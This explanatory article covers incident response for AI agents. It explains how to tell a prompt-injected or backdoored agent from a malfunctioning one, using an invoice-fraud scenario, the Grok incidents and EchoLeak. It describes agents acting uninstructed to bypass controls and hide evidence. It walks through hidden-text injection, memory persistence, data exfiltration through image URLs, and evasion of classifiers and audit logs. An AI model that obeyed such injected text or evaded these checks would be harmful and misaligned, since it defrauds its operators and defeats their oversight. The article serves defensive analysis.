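# Telling a compromised AI agent from a malfunctioning one: logs, behavioural baselines and prompt injection

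## What "compromised" and "malfunctioning" mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and act on other systems, such as by sending an email, editing a file or changing a database record. Companies give agents their own accounts and permissions. When an agent does something harmful with those permissions, investigators have to work out whether an attacker was directing it or whether it malfunctioned with no attacker involved. This is part of incident response, the work of detecting, containing, investigating and recovering from a security or safety failure.

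Compromised and malfunctioning agents call for different repairs and different reports, and sometimes the police need to be involved. Telling the two apart is hard, partly because of how agents work.

### The agent loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin describes the loop inside Codex, the company's agent for programmers. The software first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command and report the output". The software carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a closing message instead of another call. One user request can set off hundreds of calls.

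A model's context is all the text it reads before its next step. In Codex, each new prompt contains the entire previous one, so a file the agent opened at its third step is normally still in the context at its thirtieth, although the software condenses older material when space runs short. The agent's final message may reveal little of this. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it changed on the user's machine, and that its final message may be just a single line to say the job is done.

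Several parties contribute to an agent's context. In Codex, some instructions come with the product, some come from the user's configuration files, and the tools add whatever they return. The software labels each message with a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it, but the label doesn't guarantee that the model will do so. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes language models as "inherently confusable". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the explanation that a model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions, and only predicts the next piece of text. Attackers exploit this with prompt injection, which is text they place in an agent's context so that the model follows it as an instruction.

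### One action, three causes

Suppose a company has an agent that pays its suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, looks up each supplier in the company's records and schedules the payment. It also has permission to update suppliers' details. One Tuesday it changes the bank account on file for a supplier called Marlow Paper, and that evening £18,400 goes to an account that Marlow Paper does not own. The agent's log has one line for the change, which lists the agent's identity, the tool name, the supplier's number, the new account and the time.

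An attacker may be behind the request. One of that week's invoices contained a line of white text on a white background, with a notice that Marlow Paper had changed banks and an instruction to update the account before paying. No person saw the line, but the model read it with everything else and asked for the update. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker's text arrived in material that the agent retrieved.

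The cause could also be a bug in the search tool. In this case, a different supplier, Marlow Plastics, really had changed banks and sent a proper notice. When the agent searched for Marlow Plastics, the tool returned Marlow Paper's supplier number. The model then requested the update the notice called for, but with the wrong supplier number.

Another possibility is that the model made a bad choice. In this case, Marlow Paper had sent its invoice on an old template that still showed a former parent company's account. The agent was supposed to pass any mismatch between an invoice and the records to a person. The model overwrote the record instead, and the payment went through.

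In each case, the agent makes the same tool call under the same valid identity and leaves the same kind of log entry. The name of the new account's owner would help narrow down the cause, but a responder has to get it from a bank.

### Where the line runs

An agent is compromised when an adversary is directing its actions, whether through its input, its memory, its tools, its configuration or the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds). An agent is malfunctioning when it acts wrongly and no adversary is directing it. A software bug, a mistaken instruction or the model's own choice can cause a malfunction. So the white line in the invoice compromises the payment agent, while the mixed-up supplier numbers and the overwritten record are malfunctions.

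In this usage, an agent that bypasses its controls and hides the evidence is malfunctioning if nobody induced it to do so. The classification doesn't depend on how much harm the action did or how purposeful it looked.

Computer scientists drew much the same distinction well before language models. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) set out to join two fields that had developed separately, one studying systems that break and the other systems under attack. They describe a chain of fault, error and failure. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. The error is the part of the system's state that can lead to the failure, and the fault is the cause of the error. In the invoice case, the failure is the misdirected payment, the error is the wrong account number in the record, and the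 fault is whatever put it there.

They define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. The wording is careful because investigators can see an error, such as a wrong number in a database, but have to infer the fault that caused it, and two investigators can disagree about the fault while looking at the same record.

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, of which the most relevant here is the objective of the people involved. Malicious faults are those that somebody introduces to cause harm. They include malicious logic inside the software, such as a Trojan horse or a trapdoor, and attempts at intrusion from outside. Nonmalicious faults divide by intent into mistakes, where a person did something without being aware of it, and bad decisions, where a person acted deliberately but made the wrong choice. The white line in the invoice is a malicious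 fault, and the bug in the search tool is a programmer's mistake.

The model's decision to overwrite the record fits the taxonomy less well, since human-made faults are sorted by human intent and no human intended this. One could call it a development fault, a weakness left by training that the odd invoice exposed. One could also treat the agent as an operator, since Avižienis and colleagues allow "other systems", as well as people, to be users and administrators. Their taxonomy has a class for operators who knowingly break a procedure without realising what damage will follow. Both readings make the decision a nonmalicious fault, so the main distinction still holds, but neither explains much about why the model did it. The 2004 paper did allow for such behaviour, listing "emergent properties" like those of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, among the challenges expected to arrive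 unannounced.

### The definition in the October 2026 guidance

In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued voluntary guidance that formally makes this distinction. It followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). The guidance uses "Super Intelligence" (SI), now the US government's preferred term for AI.

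NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten practices, intended primarily for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say they may also apply to those who deploy such agents. Its central term is "SI control incident". An event counts as one only if an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it.

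A footnote excludes actions that result from an adversarial prompt injection or an intentionally backdoored model. The agencies count these actions as instructed, so they do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. Most people would call the payment agent's action unauthorised, since nobody at the company told it to act on the white line, but the agencies' usage makes it an instructed action because somebody gave the instruction.

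NIST, NSA and CISA compare the term with the older "cybersecurity incident" in a second footnote. A control incident originates in the AI system, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a system or a body of information. The two can overlap, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers without anyone directing it to. A control incident can also fall outside computer security, and the agencies give the example of an agent that makes unauthorised financial transactions.

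NIST had categorised incidents slightly differently that spring. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May, proposed two categories. "AI under attack", in which the AI is the object, includes prompt injection, poisoned training data and stolen models. "Misuse or malfunction", in which the AI is the subject, includes hallucination, reward hacking (a model scoring well by a route that its designers did not intend) and criminals' use of a model as a tool. Both categories therefore include adversaries. A gang that runs its own agent to commit fraud falls under misuse in this scheme. Under the October definition, the same gang is presumably the operator and its agent is doing as instructed, so there is no control incident.

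Parts of the October definition are easy to apply to Marlow Paper. A responder can see that money went astray, which bears on whether the action was significant, and can check whether the agent broke the company's rules. It is harder to tell whether the action was "uninstructed". This is a control incident if the model overwrote the record on its own, against its instructions, and £18,400 is significant enough, but not if the model was following the white line.

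The bug is hard to classify. Nobody told the agent to alter Marlow Paper's record, so the action was literally uninstructed. But the agent evaded no control, and it is debatable whether it was the source of the problem. The agencies define an agent to include both the model and its scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools. A faulty search function is therefore part of the agent if it is in the scaffolding, but not if it is in the company's supplier database. The classification would then depend largely on which team maintains the search function.

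An investigator therefore has to find the cause before applying the definition, because the tool call is identical in all three stories. To establish that the behaviour was "uninstructed", the investigator has to exclude every route by which an adversary could have reached the agent. A clean invoice rules out only one route, since the adversary could still have used the agent's memory, tools, configuration or model weights. In practice, "control incident" can only be a provisional label until late in an investigation, and any count of such incidents will depend on how many investigations got that far.

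This is a drawback of the definition, but hardly a reason to drop it. Arson is also a finding about cause, and fire crews fight the fire before anyone has established it. The drawback matters when a procedure requires the label before the cause is known. NIST may be moving towards such a procedure. Raunak and Cihon plan separate work on responding to attacks and on responding to misuse and malfunction, and a responder with an unexplained bank change would not know which of the two to consult.

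### Hard cases

Some cases are hard to classify even when the facts are known. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked it about baseball, video games or the name of a streaming service. Grok is simpler than the payment agent, but it also posts in public without anyone approving each reply. According to Newsday (2025), outsiders first suspected an error. The investor Paul Graham thought it looked like a bug from a recent patch. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, noticed that the replies kept making nearly identical points, although a chatbot's answers normally vary. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and made a mistake that caused it to appear far more often than intended.

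Late the next day, xAI said an employee had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok had instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. A co-founder attributed that change to an employee who had not yet absorbed the company's culture and had not asked anyone for confirmation.

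Whether Grok was compromised in May depends on the intent of the employee who wrote the instructions it followed. That employee had access but no authority to make the change. Avižienis and colleagues class it as an intrusion attempt when administrators exceed their rights with a malicious objective, even though they work inside the organisation. If they break a procedure without understanding the consequences, they have made a bad decision, which is a nonmalicious fault. xAI has not made the employee's motive public. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the company disclosed neither who made the change nor how.

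More than a year later, it is still unclear whether Grok was compromised or malfunctioning, because the employee's motive is unknown. The October definition can classify the case without a motive. Whether the employee counts as part of the operator or as an adversary, one of the two instructed the action, so there was no control incident. The definition gives an odd result only if a well-meaning employee acting without permission counts as neither. Grok's posts would then be "uninstructed", although Grok was following a written instruction.

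An adversary can compromise an agent months before it misbehaves by planting a backdoor in its model. For example, somebody could tamper with the training of the model behind the payment agent so that it changes a supplier's bank details whenever an invoice carries a certain order number. In the 2004 taxonomy this is malicious logic, closely related to the trapdoor and the logic bomb, and NIST, NSA and CISA explicitly name it as a source of instructed actions. When the agent changes the details, its context contains no instruction to do so, and an investigator who read all of it would probably conclude that the model had made a bad choice. An honest supplier might even trigger the change by using that order number by chance. The agent is still compromised, because an adversary chose the action and built the mechanism that produces it. The agencies' word "intentionally" separates this case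 from a similar quirk that ordinary training data could leave in a model without anyone planning it. That quirk would be a malfunction, even though the behaviour could look exactly the same.

A more ordinary case is a careless instruction. A finance manager who is tired of stalled payments writes into the agent's instructions, "If the bank details on an invoice differ from our records, update the records." An invoice then arrives on Marlow Paper's old template, and the agent updates the records as instructed. No adversary is involved, so this is a malfunction. Avižienis and colleagues call the cause a specification fault, meaning that the system meets its specification but the specification is wrong. They note that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, through its consequences, and that failures can be "subjective and disputable". The update is not a control incident, because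 the operator directed it. Malfunctions are therefore a wider class than uninstructed actions, and the two terms are not interchangeable.

The same instruction also lets a thief steal money by sending an invoice with a false account number printed in plain sight. The agent follows the manager's rule and pays the thief, as a human clerk might. Whether the thief "directed" the agent depends on how strictly one takes the verb. The thief chose the outcome and arranged the input to bring it about, which seems enough to call the agent compromised, even though it followed no instruction from the thief and the attack was not a prompt injection.

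Some attacks succeed only because of a bug. Suppose the company requires a person to approve every change of bank details, but a programming error skips the approval when an invoice arrives at a weekend. The white line gets through on a Saturday. An investigator who finds the error might close the case as a software fault, which would be only half right. Avižienis and colleagues treat the attack and the bug as separate faults, an external one that does the harm and an internal one, the vulnerability, that lets it in. They hold that an external fault cannot cause an error unless a vulnerability is already there. If so, every successful attack involves a weakness in the system, and finding one is not evidence against an attack. Prompt injection always exploits at least one weakness, the model's failure to keep data and instructions apart. It is sensible to classify the action by who directed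 it and record the bug as a contributing cause, which the agencies' phrase "primary cause" allows.

A second Grok episode shows that a single case can involve both kinds of failure. In July 2025 the chatbot posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that, according to xAI, a software update had reactivated obsolete instructions for 16 hours. xAI experimented with the instructions to identify the lines responsible. One told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremist posts in the same thread. Musk had said that the bot was too compliant with users' prompts and too easy to manipulate, which suggests that some users were steering it on purpose. In other cases it produced such material unprompted. On that account, the same bug caused all the replies, but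 those that users deliberately elicited also involved an adversary, at least in a loose sense, while the rest were malfunctions.

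## How a prompt injection changes what an agent does

If users steered Grok in July 2025, they did it by writing to the chatbot directly. The thief who wrote the white line in Marlow Paper's invoice needs only the email address that receives invoices, and has no account at the company or direct contact with the payment agent.

### From the invoice to the payment

When the agent gets to the invoice in the inbox, it makes a tool call to open the attachment, and the tool returns its words as plain text. The text usually loses its colour, so the white line looks like any other. The model receives the supplier's name, the amount due, the payment terms and the forged notice as one passage.

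The software adds this passage to the context. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary programs, which have separate inputs for different kinds of material. An agent keeps everything in a single context, and only markers in the text show where one source ends and the next begins. The company's standing instructions, the employee's request to pay the week's invoices and the thief's line are now all part of one text.

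The model then generates a request to change Marlow Paper's bank account, whereas after a clean invoice it would look up the supplier. This is the only step that differs from a normal day. The software checks that the request is well formed and that the agent may edit supplier records, then runs the update under the agent's identity. When the agent later pays Marlow Paper, it looks up the account, finds the thief's number and sends £18,400.

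The thief did not steal a password or install any software. The email system, database and bank all worked properly, so the attack left different traces from a conventional break-in.

### Why models follow text they should only read

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website inserts a visitor's form input directly into a database command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and get the database to run it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never interprets it as SQL.

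In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar fix. Programmers can fix SQL injection by enforcing the database's distinction between instructions and data, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no such distinction. Developers can therefore make an attack less likely to work, by training the model to favour its operator's instructions, marking outside text as data or scanning it for attacks, but they can't rule it out. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers can fix SQL injection.

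Better labels would still leave a problem, because an agent often has to act on what it reads. The payment agent takes the amount and due date from the invoice, and a genuine notice that a supplier has changed banks is also outside text that leads to a change in the records. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks and built a benchmark, AgentPI, around five kinds of them. They tested eight defences, and none was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time. Many defences had looked effective on earlier benchmarks because they suppressed what the agent read, but that would be little help to an agent that has to read invoices. A forged notice may even have the same wording as a genuine one, so a phone call to the supplier would establish whether the supplier sent it more reliably than any study of the text.

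### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating prompt injection as a form of the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program misuses its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the operating system let it write to the directory that held both the statistics file and the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing information.

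The user relied on the compiler's permission to write there. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters" and can't keep their authority apart. The payment agent is in much the same position, since it holds the company's authority over supplier records while working from documents that outsiders wrote. Checking the agent's identity and permissions doesn't help, because both are in order. Hardy leaves open whether the user meant harm, and the overwritten file would have looked the same either way.

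Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with "capabilities", references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The compiler would then write debugging output only through a capability the user had supplied, and the user had none for the billing file. This works because the programmer knows which output belongs to whom. A language model has no equally reliable way to track whose request it is carrying out, so David C recommends limiting the damage with ordinary code outside the model.

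David C endorses a rule from an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The payment agent then couldn't edit bank details while a supplier's invoice was in its context. Strictly applied, the rule would also stop the agent from scheduling payments, since no supplier may do that, and a person would have to approve each one. That would be safer, but it would remove much of the reason for having the agent.

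### Routes into the context

An attacker can get text into the context in several ways, which differ in who can use them and how long the text stays there.

The simplest way to inject an instruction is to type it to the agent as a user, which security researchers call direct prompt injection. Anyone can try this on a public chatbot, but only employees can try it on the payment agent, so an investigator has a short list of suspects.

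Indirect prompt injection, which arrives through retrieved content, goes back to Greshake and colleagues (2023), who demonstrated it against several applications already in use (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). Web pages, emails, shared documents and database entries can all carry the injected text, and the attacker doesn't have to pick a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example in which an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes. If the attack works, it compromises every agent that summarises the message.

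Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. An agent's prompt includes a description of what each of its tools is for. Suppose the company installs a currency converter from an outside developer. The developer's description then enters the context in every session, even when nobody needs a conversion. A hostile sentence in that description could change how the model handles bank details even if every invoice were clean. The developer could add the sentence in an update months after the company approved the tool. "Skills", the packaged instructions that extend what an agent can do, carry a similar risk. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which an automated process produced poisoned skills.

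An attack can also outlast the session in which it arrived, because many agents save notes that the software loads into the context of later sessions. Suppose the white line gets the payment agent to save a note that Marlow Paper has a new account number. The session ends with nothing visibly wrong, and someone deletes the invoice. Three weeks later, an employee asks the agent to pay a genuine invoice from Marlow Paper. The software loads the note, the model treats it as established, and the agent pays the thief.

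That later session contains no request for the change from outside the company. An investigator would have to find out when the agent wrote the note and what was in its context at the time. The payment would also be misdirected if the model had misread an honest letter and written the note with no attacker involved. Log files can also carry injected instructions, according to research that Wang and colleagues review, which is a concern for anyone who plans to have a second agent read the first agent's logs.

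### How often attacks succeed

Published success rates for 2026 range from zero to 100%, mostly because the tests differ. The largest public test is a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each scenario let contestants place text in one spot, such as the body of an email. Contestants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent took the action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it.

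Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to an attacker who gets a single turn, because real attackers know much less about their targets. However, the secrecy requirement lowers the measured rates, since an attack that worked but showed up in the reply did not count as a success.

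Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It turns the most transferable attacks into a benchmark. In July, Anthropic reported results for 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

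By September the benchmark had grown to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Anthropic reported an attack success rate for Claude Fable 5.1 of 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% with 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8%. Between the two tests, the benchmark had gained new attacks, and Anthropic had changed the set-up so that a safety filter passed some requests to an older model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 in November.

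If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For GPT-5.6 Sol, with *p* = 3.1% and *k* = 15, this is about 38%, nearly twice the measured 20.0%. Presumably the successes cluster, with attacks succeeding easily in some scenarios and almost never in others. If so, an average rate is a poor guide to the risk for one particular agent, and the payment agent may be much safer or much more exposed than the benchmark suggests.

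Which model ranks as safest depends on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's own August results, in which indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against its sibling Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna had the lowest rate in those tests but the highest of the three on Gray Swan's July benchmark, at 43.9% within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol. The route of attack also made a large difference in OpenAI's tests, where direct attacks on Sol succeeded only about 0.05% of the time.

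The study closest to the invoice example has the worst results. Zhu and colleagues simulated a banking agent and hid instructions in the data its tools returned, such as transaction notes. They combined 16 tasks, nine attacker goals and four styles of attack into 576 scenarios, and ran them on nine openly available models. The attacks hijacked between 82% and 100% of the runs, depending on the model. The models were small, and some were years old. A company that pays for a leading model should do far better, but small models are cheap to run, and many companies may choose one for routine work like paying invoices.

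### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Many of these figures come from fixed collections of attacks, but a determined attacker would not stick to those. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own rules). Some of the attacks came from programs that repeatedly varied a text and kept whatever worked best, and others came from an online contest with more than 500 participants.

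The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences, which mark text by its source or repeat the user's request, had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks but let through over 95% of adapted ones. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, in some tests, the confidence score of the detector they were trying to fool. A thief who emails invoices to a company has neither that feedback nor a copy of the company's set-up to practise on. The researchers also grant that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

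Later results on 2026 models follow the same pattern. Gray Swan makes Shade, an automated attacker that improves through practice. For Anthropic's September tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan then repeated the test with a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models using extended thinking, which reason at length before acting. "Probes" are an extra safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them.

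| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when the attacker was stronger, with no change to the model. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, because it had trained on the test scenarios and real attackers rarely get 200 tries unnoticed. That is reasonable, but a low rate still depends on the attacker as well as the model. An investigator who reads that a model resists 97% of attacks can't infer much about how it would fare against someone who had prepared for months.

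The Fable 5.1 figure also reflects an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a filter that screens for cybersecurity misuse diverted about 64% of requests to it. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. After an incident, it is therefore worth checking which model produced the harmful tool call, since it may not be the one the company thought it was using.

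The most encouraging results come from browser agents. In July, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 test environments when its strongest safeguards were on, and The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The September version of the test made ten attempts in each of 110 environments. No attempt succeeded against Fable 5.1 with the safeguards on, compared with 2.64% without them. But those attacks had been developed in tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to the new safeguards. Given Nasr and colleagues' results with adaptive attacks, it seems premature to call the problem solved.

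### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of these tests measures how often attackers try prompt injection on working agents. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their results as real-world frequencies, and TechRepublic gives the same warning about OpenAI's. There is other evidence that real systems are exposed. David C writes that people regularly report prompt injection in systems that use generative AI. Zhu and colleagues point to EchoLeak, a 2025 case in which carefully written emails could get past an assistant's guardrails and make it silently send out sensitive files. Gray Swan is now running a three-week bug bounty against production agents, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. This should give more realistic success rates, though it won't show how many criminals are trying prompt injection.

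Any count of real prompt injection attacks would have large gaps. Probably nobody notices a hidden instruction that the model ignores, and a company that blames the model for a successful attack will record it as a malfunction.

A responder can't judge from a success rate alone whether an attack is the more likely explanation, because that also depends on how many attacks are attempted. Suppose the payment agent wrongly changes bank details twice a year on its own, and 1% of poisoned invoices succeed. If attackers send 20 such invoices a year, the company should expect 0.2 successful attacks, a tenth of the number of malfunctions. If they send 1,000, it should expect ten, five times the number of malfunctions. The model is equally robust in both cases, so the responder at Marlow Paper's customer would learn more from searching the inbox for other poisoned invoices than from reading the model's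 system card.

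## What traces an injection leaves, compared with a conventional intrusion

A company that loses £18,400 will look for signs of a break-in. It probably has tools that scan files for malware, flag logins from unusual places, record which programs run on each machine and monitor traffic leaving its network. These tools mainly catch intruders who break in and then do things the company's staff and software don't normally do. The thief who wrote the white line did neither, so the theft may not have triggered any of these tools.

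### The two kinds of attack, stage by stage

Security analysts often describe an intrusion as a "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attacker takes. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides prompt injection attacks into seven such stages, starting with getting text into the model's context. It reports at least 15 attacks on working products that went through four or more stages.

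The table compares six stages. Its third column describes a fairly noisy conventional intruder, the kind these sensors catch best.

| Stage | Usual sensor | Conventional intrusion | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Malware signatures | An attachment or download that matches a known malicious program | An email, web page or document with hostile text in it, which matches nothing |
| Execution | Process monitor | An unfamiliar program, or a word processor that opens a command line | The agent's normal software, making calls within its permissions |
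| Use of credentials | Login alert | A login from a new country or device, perhaps after failed attempts | No new login, because the agent already has a session |
| Persistence | Process monitor | A new program that restarts with the machine | A note in the agent's memory, or a poisoned document that it will read again |
| Movement to other systems | Login alert and network monitor | Logins and connections between machines that rarely communicate | A message or shared file that a second agent reads, or a call to another connected service |
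| Removal of data | Network monitor | A large transfer to an unfamiliar address | A small request or email through an approved service, sometimes from the AI provider's own servers |

Most of these sensors look for signs that someone is gaining access, which the payment agent already has. The thief's text is not a program, so a malware scanner has nothing to match, and the agent's software makes the change in a session the company set up.

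Injection also removes an early warning. Conventional attackers usually scout a target before they break in, and their scanning may show up in the logs. Brodt and colleagues point out that with injection, the scouting comes after entry, and the injected text directs it. A longer line of white text could have told the payment agent to find the suppliers with the largest unpaid invoices, and those searches would have looked like routine work.

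Many conventional intruders, however, leave far fewer traces than the one in the table. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, as attackers used valid credentials and approved connections between services. That figure covers only the activity CrowdStrike detected. An intruder who signs in with a stolen password and then uses the victim's own software may also trigger no alerts from the malware scanner or the process monitor.

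The clearest remaining difference is that an injection has no login of its own. A person with a stolen password has to sign in from some device at some address, and a responder can ask the account's owner whether they made that login.

### EchoLeak from the defender's side

EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is an example. Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving material from their emails, files and chats. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that researchers at Aim Labs found a way to steal that material by sending an employee one email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

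According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both published in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers, so there was no real investigation to study. But the published details are enough to work out what evidence a victim would have had.

The attack began when an employee received an email that contained instructions. Later, the employee asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with other material. It followed the instructions, putting an image in its answer and writing the most sensitive information it could find into the image's web address. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, which sent the information out.

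The email would have been in the mailbox, with its sender and time of arrival. It had no malicious attachment. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch injected instructions, but Aim Labs got past it by wording the email as if it were addressed to a person and never mentioning AI. The email would still have looked odd to anyone who opened it, because it repeated the same instructions under a series of headings, such as guides to onboarding and to leave of absence. The researchers did this so that Copilot would retrieve the email for many different questions. A responder who suspected an injection could have searched for text like that, but no alert would have prompted the search.

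The attacker left no login record because they never logged in. Only employees could use Copilot, which ran with the victim's access.

Copilot's audit log would have had an entry for the conversation. According to Microsoft's documentation from 2025, an entry included the user, the time, the application and the files or emails that Copilot accessed. One field indicated whether the user's prompt was an attempted jailbreak, but this user had asked an innocent question. The documentation listed no field for an injection in retrieved material. Microsoft has since added one, XPIADetected, but it would presumably have read "false" here because the classifier missed the email.

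The log did not contain the conversation. TechInformed quotes Microsoft's 2026 guidance that "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text", and investigators have to get the text from separate tools. The text mattered in this case because Copilot's answer contained the image's full address, which included the attacker's server and the stolen information.

Even the list of accessed files was unreliable at the time. In July 2025, a researcher at the security company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log recording the access. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports that asking Copilot not to link to the file was enough to cause this. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the same gap, which Microsoft fixed that August. The EchoLeak email told Copilot not to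 refer to it, citing compliance. It seems possible that such an instruction could also keep an email out of the log, but neither Ravia nor Pistachio reports testing this.

The network records would have been misleading. Copilot's web page could load images only from approved addresses, so Aim Labs routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that fetches content from other sites. A monitor that recorded only domain names would have shown an employee's browser contacting Teams, though one that decrypted web traffic and kept full addresses could have captured the attacker's server name. The final connection may have run from Microsoft's servers to the attacker's, outside the victim's network. The employee would have seen only what looked like a broken image.

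A determined responder could have reconstructed the attack from the email, the text of the conversation and the full web address, but none of the usual sensors would have prompted anyone to try. Some of the best evidence was probably in Microsoft's own server logs, so customers had to rely largely on Microsoft's word about whether they had been victims.

A similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, did not leave even a browser request. Researchers hid instructions in an email that ChatGPT's Deep Research feature read through a connection to Gmail. The feature ran on the provider's servers and sent the data out from there. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the transfer could therefore be absent from both the user's browser and the company's records of its own machines.

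### Injection is hard to see, but not undetectable

An injection can leave at least three kinds of trace. The first is the hostile text itself, if somebody kept the document or the context. The second is an unusual destination, such as an email address or bank account the company has never dealt with. The third is a tool call the task didn't need. Paying an ordinary invoice doesn't involve changing the supplier's bank details, so the payment agent's update would stand out to anyone who compared it with the request.

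Of these traces, the white line is the most useful for telling an attack from a malfunction, because a supplier has no honest reason to hide instructions to an AI agent in an invoice. The unneeded update and the new account number show that something went wrong, but they would also be there if the model had copied old details from an outdated template.

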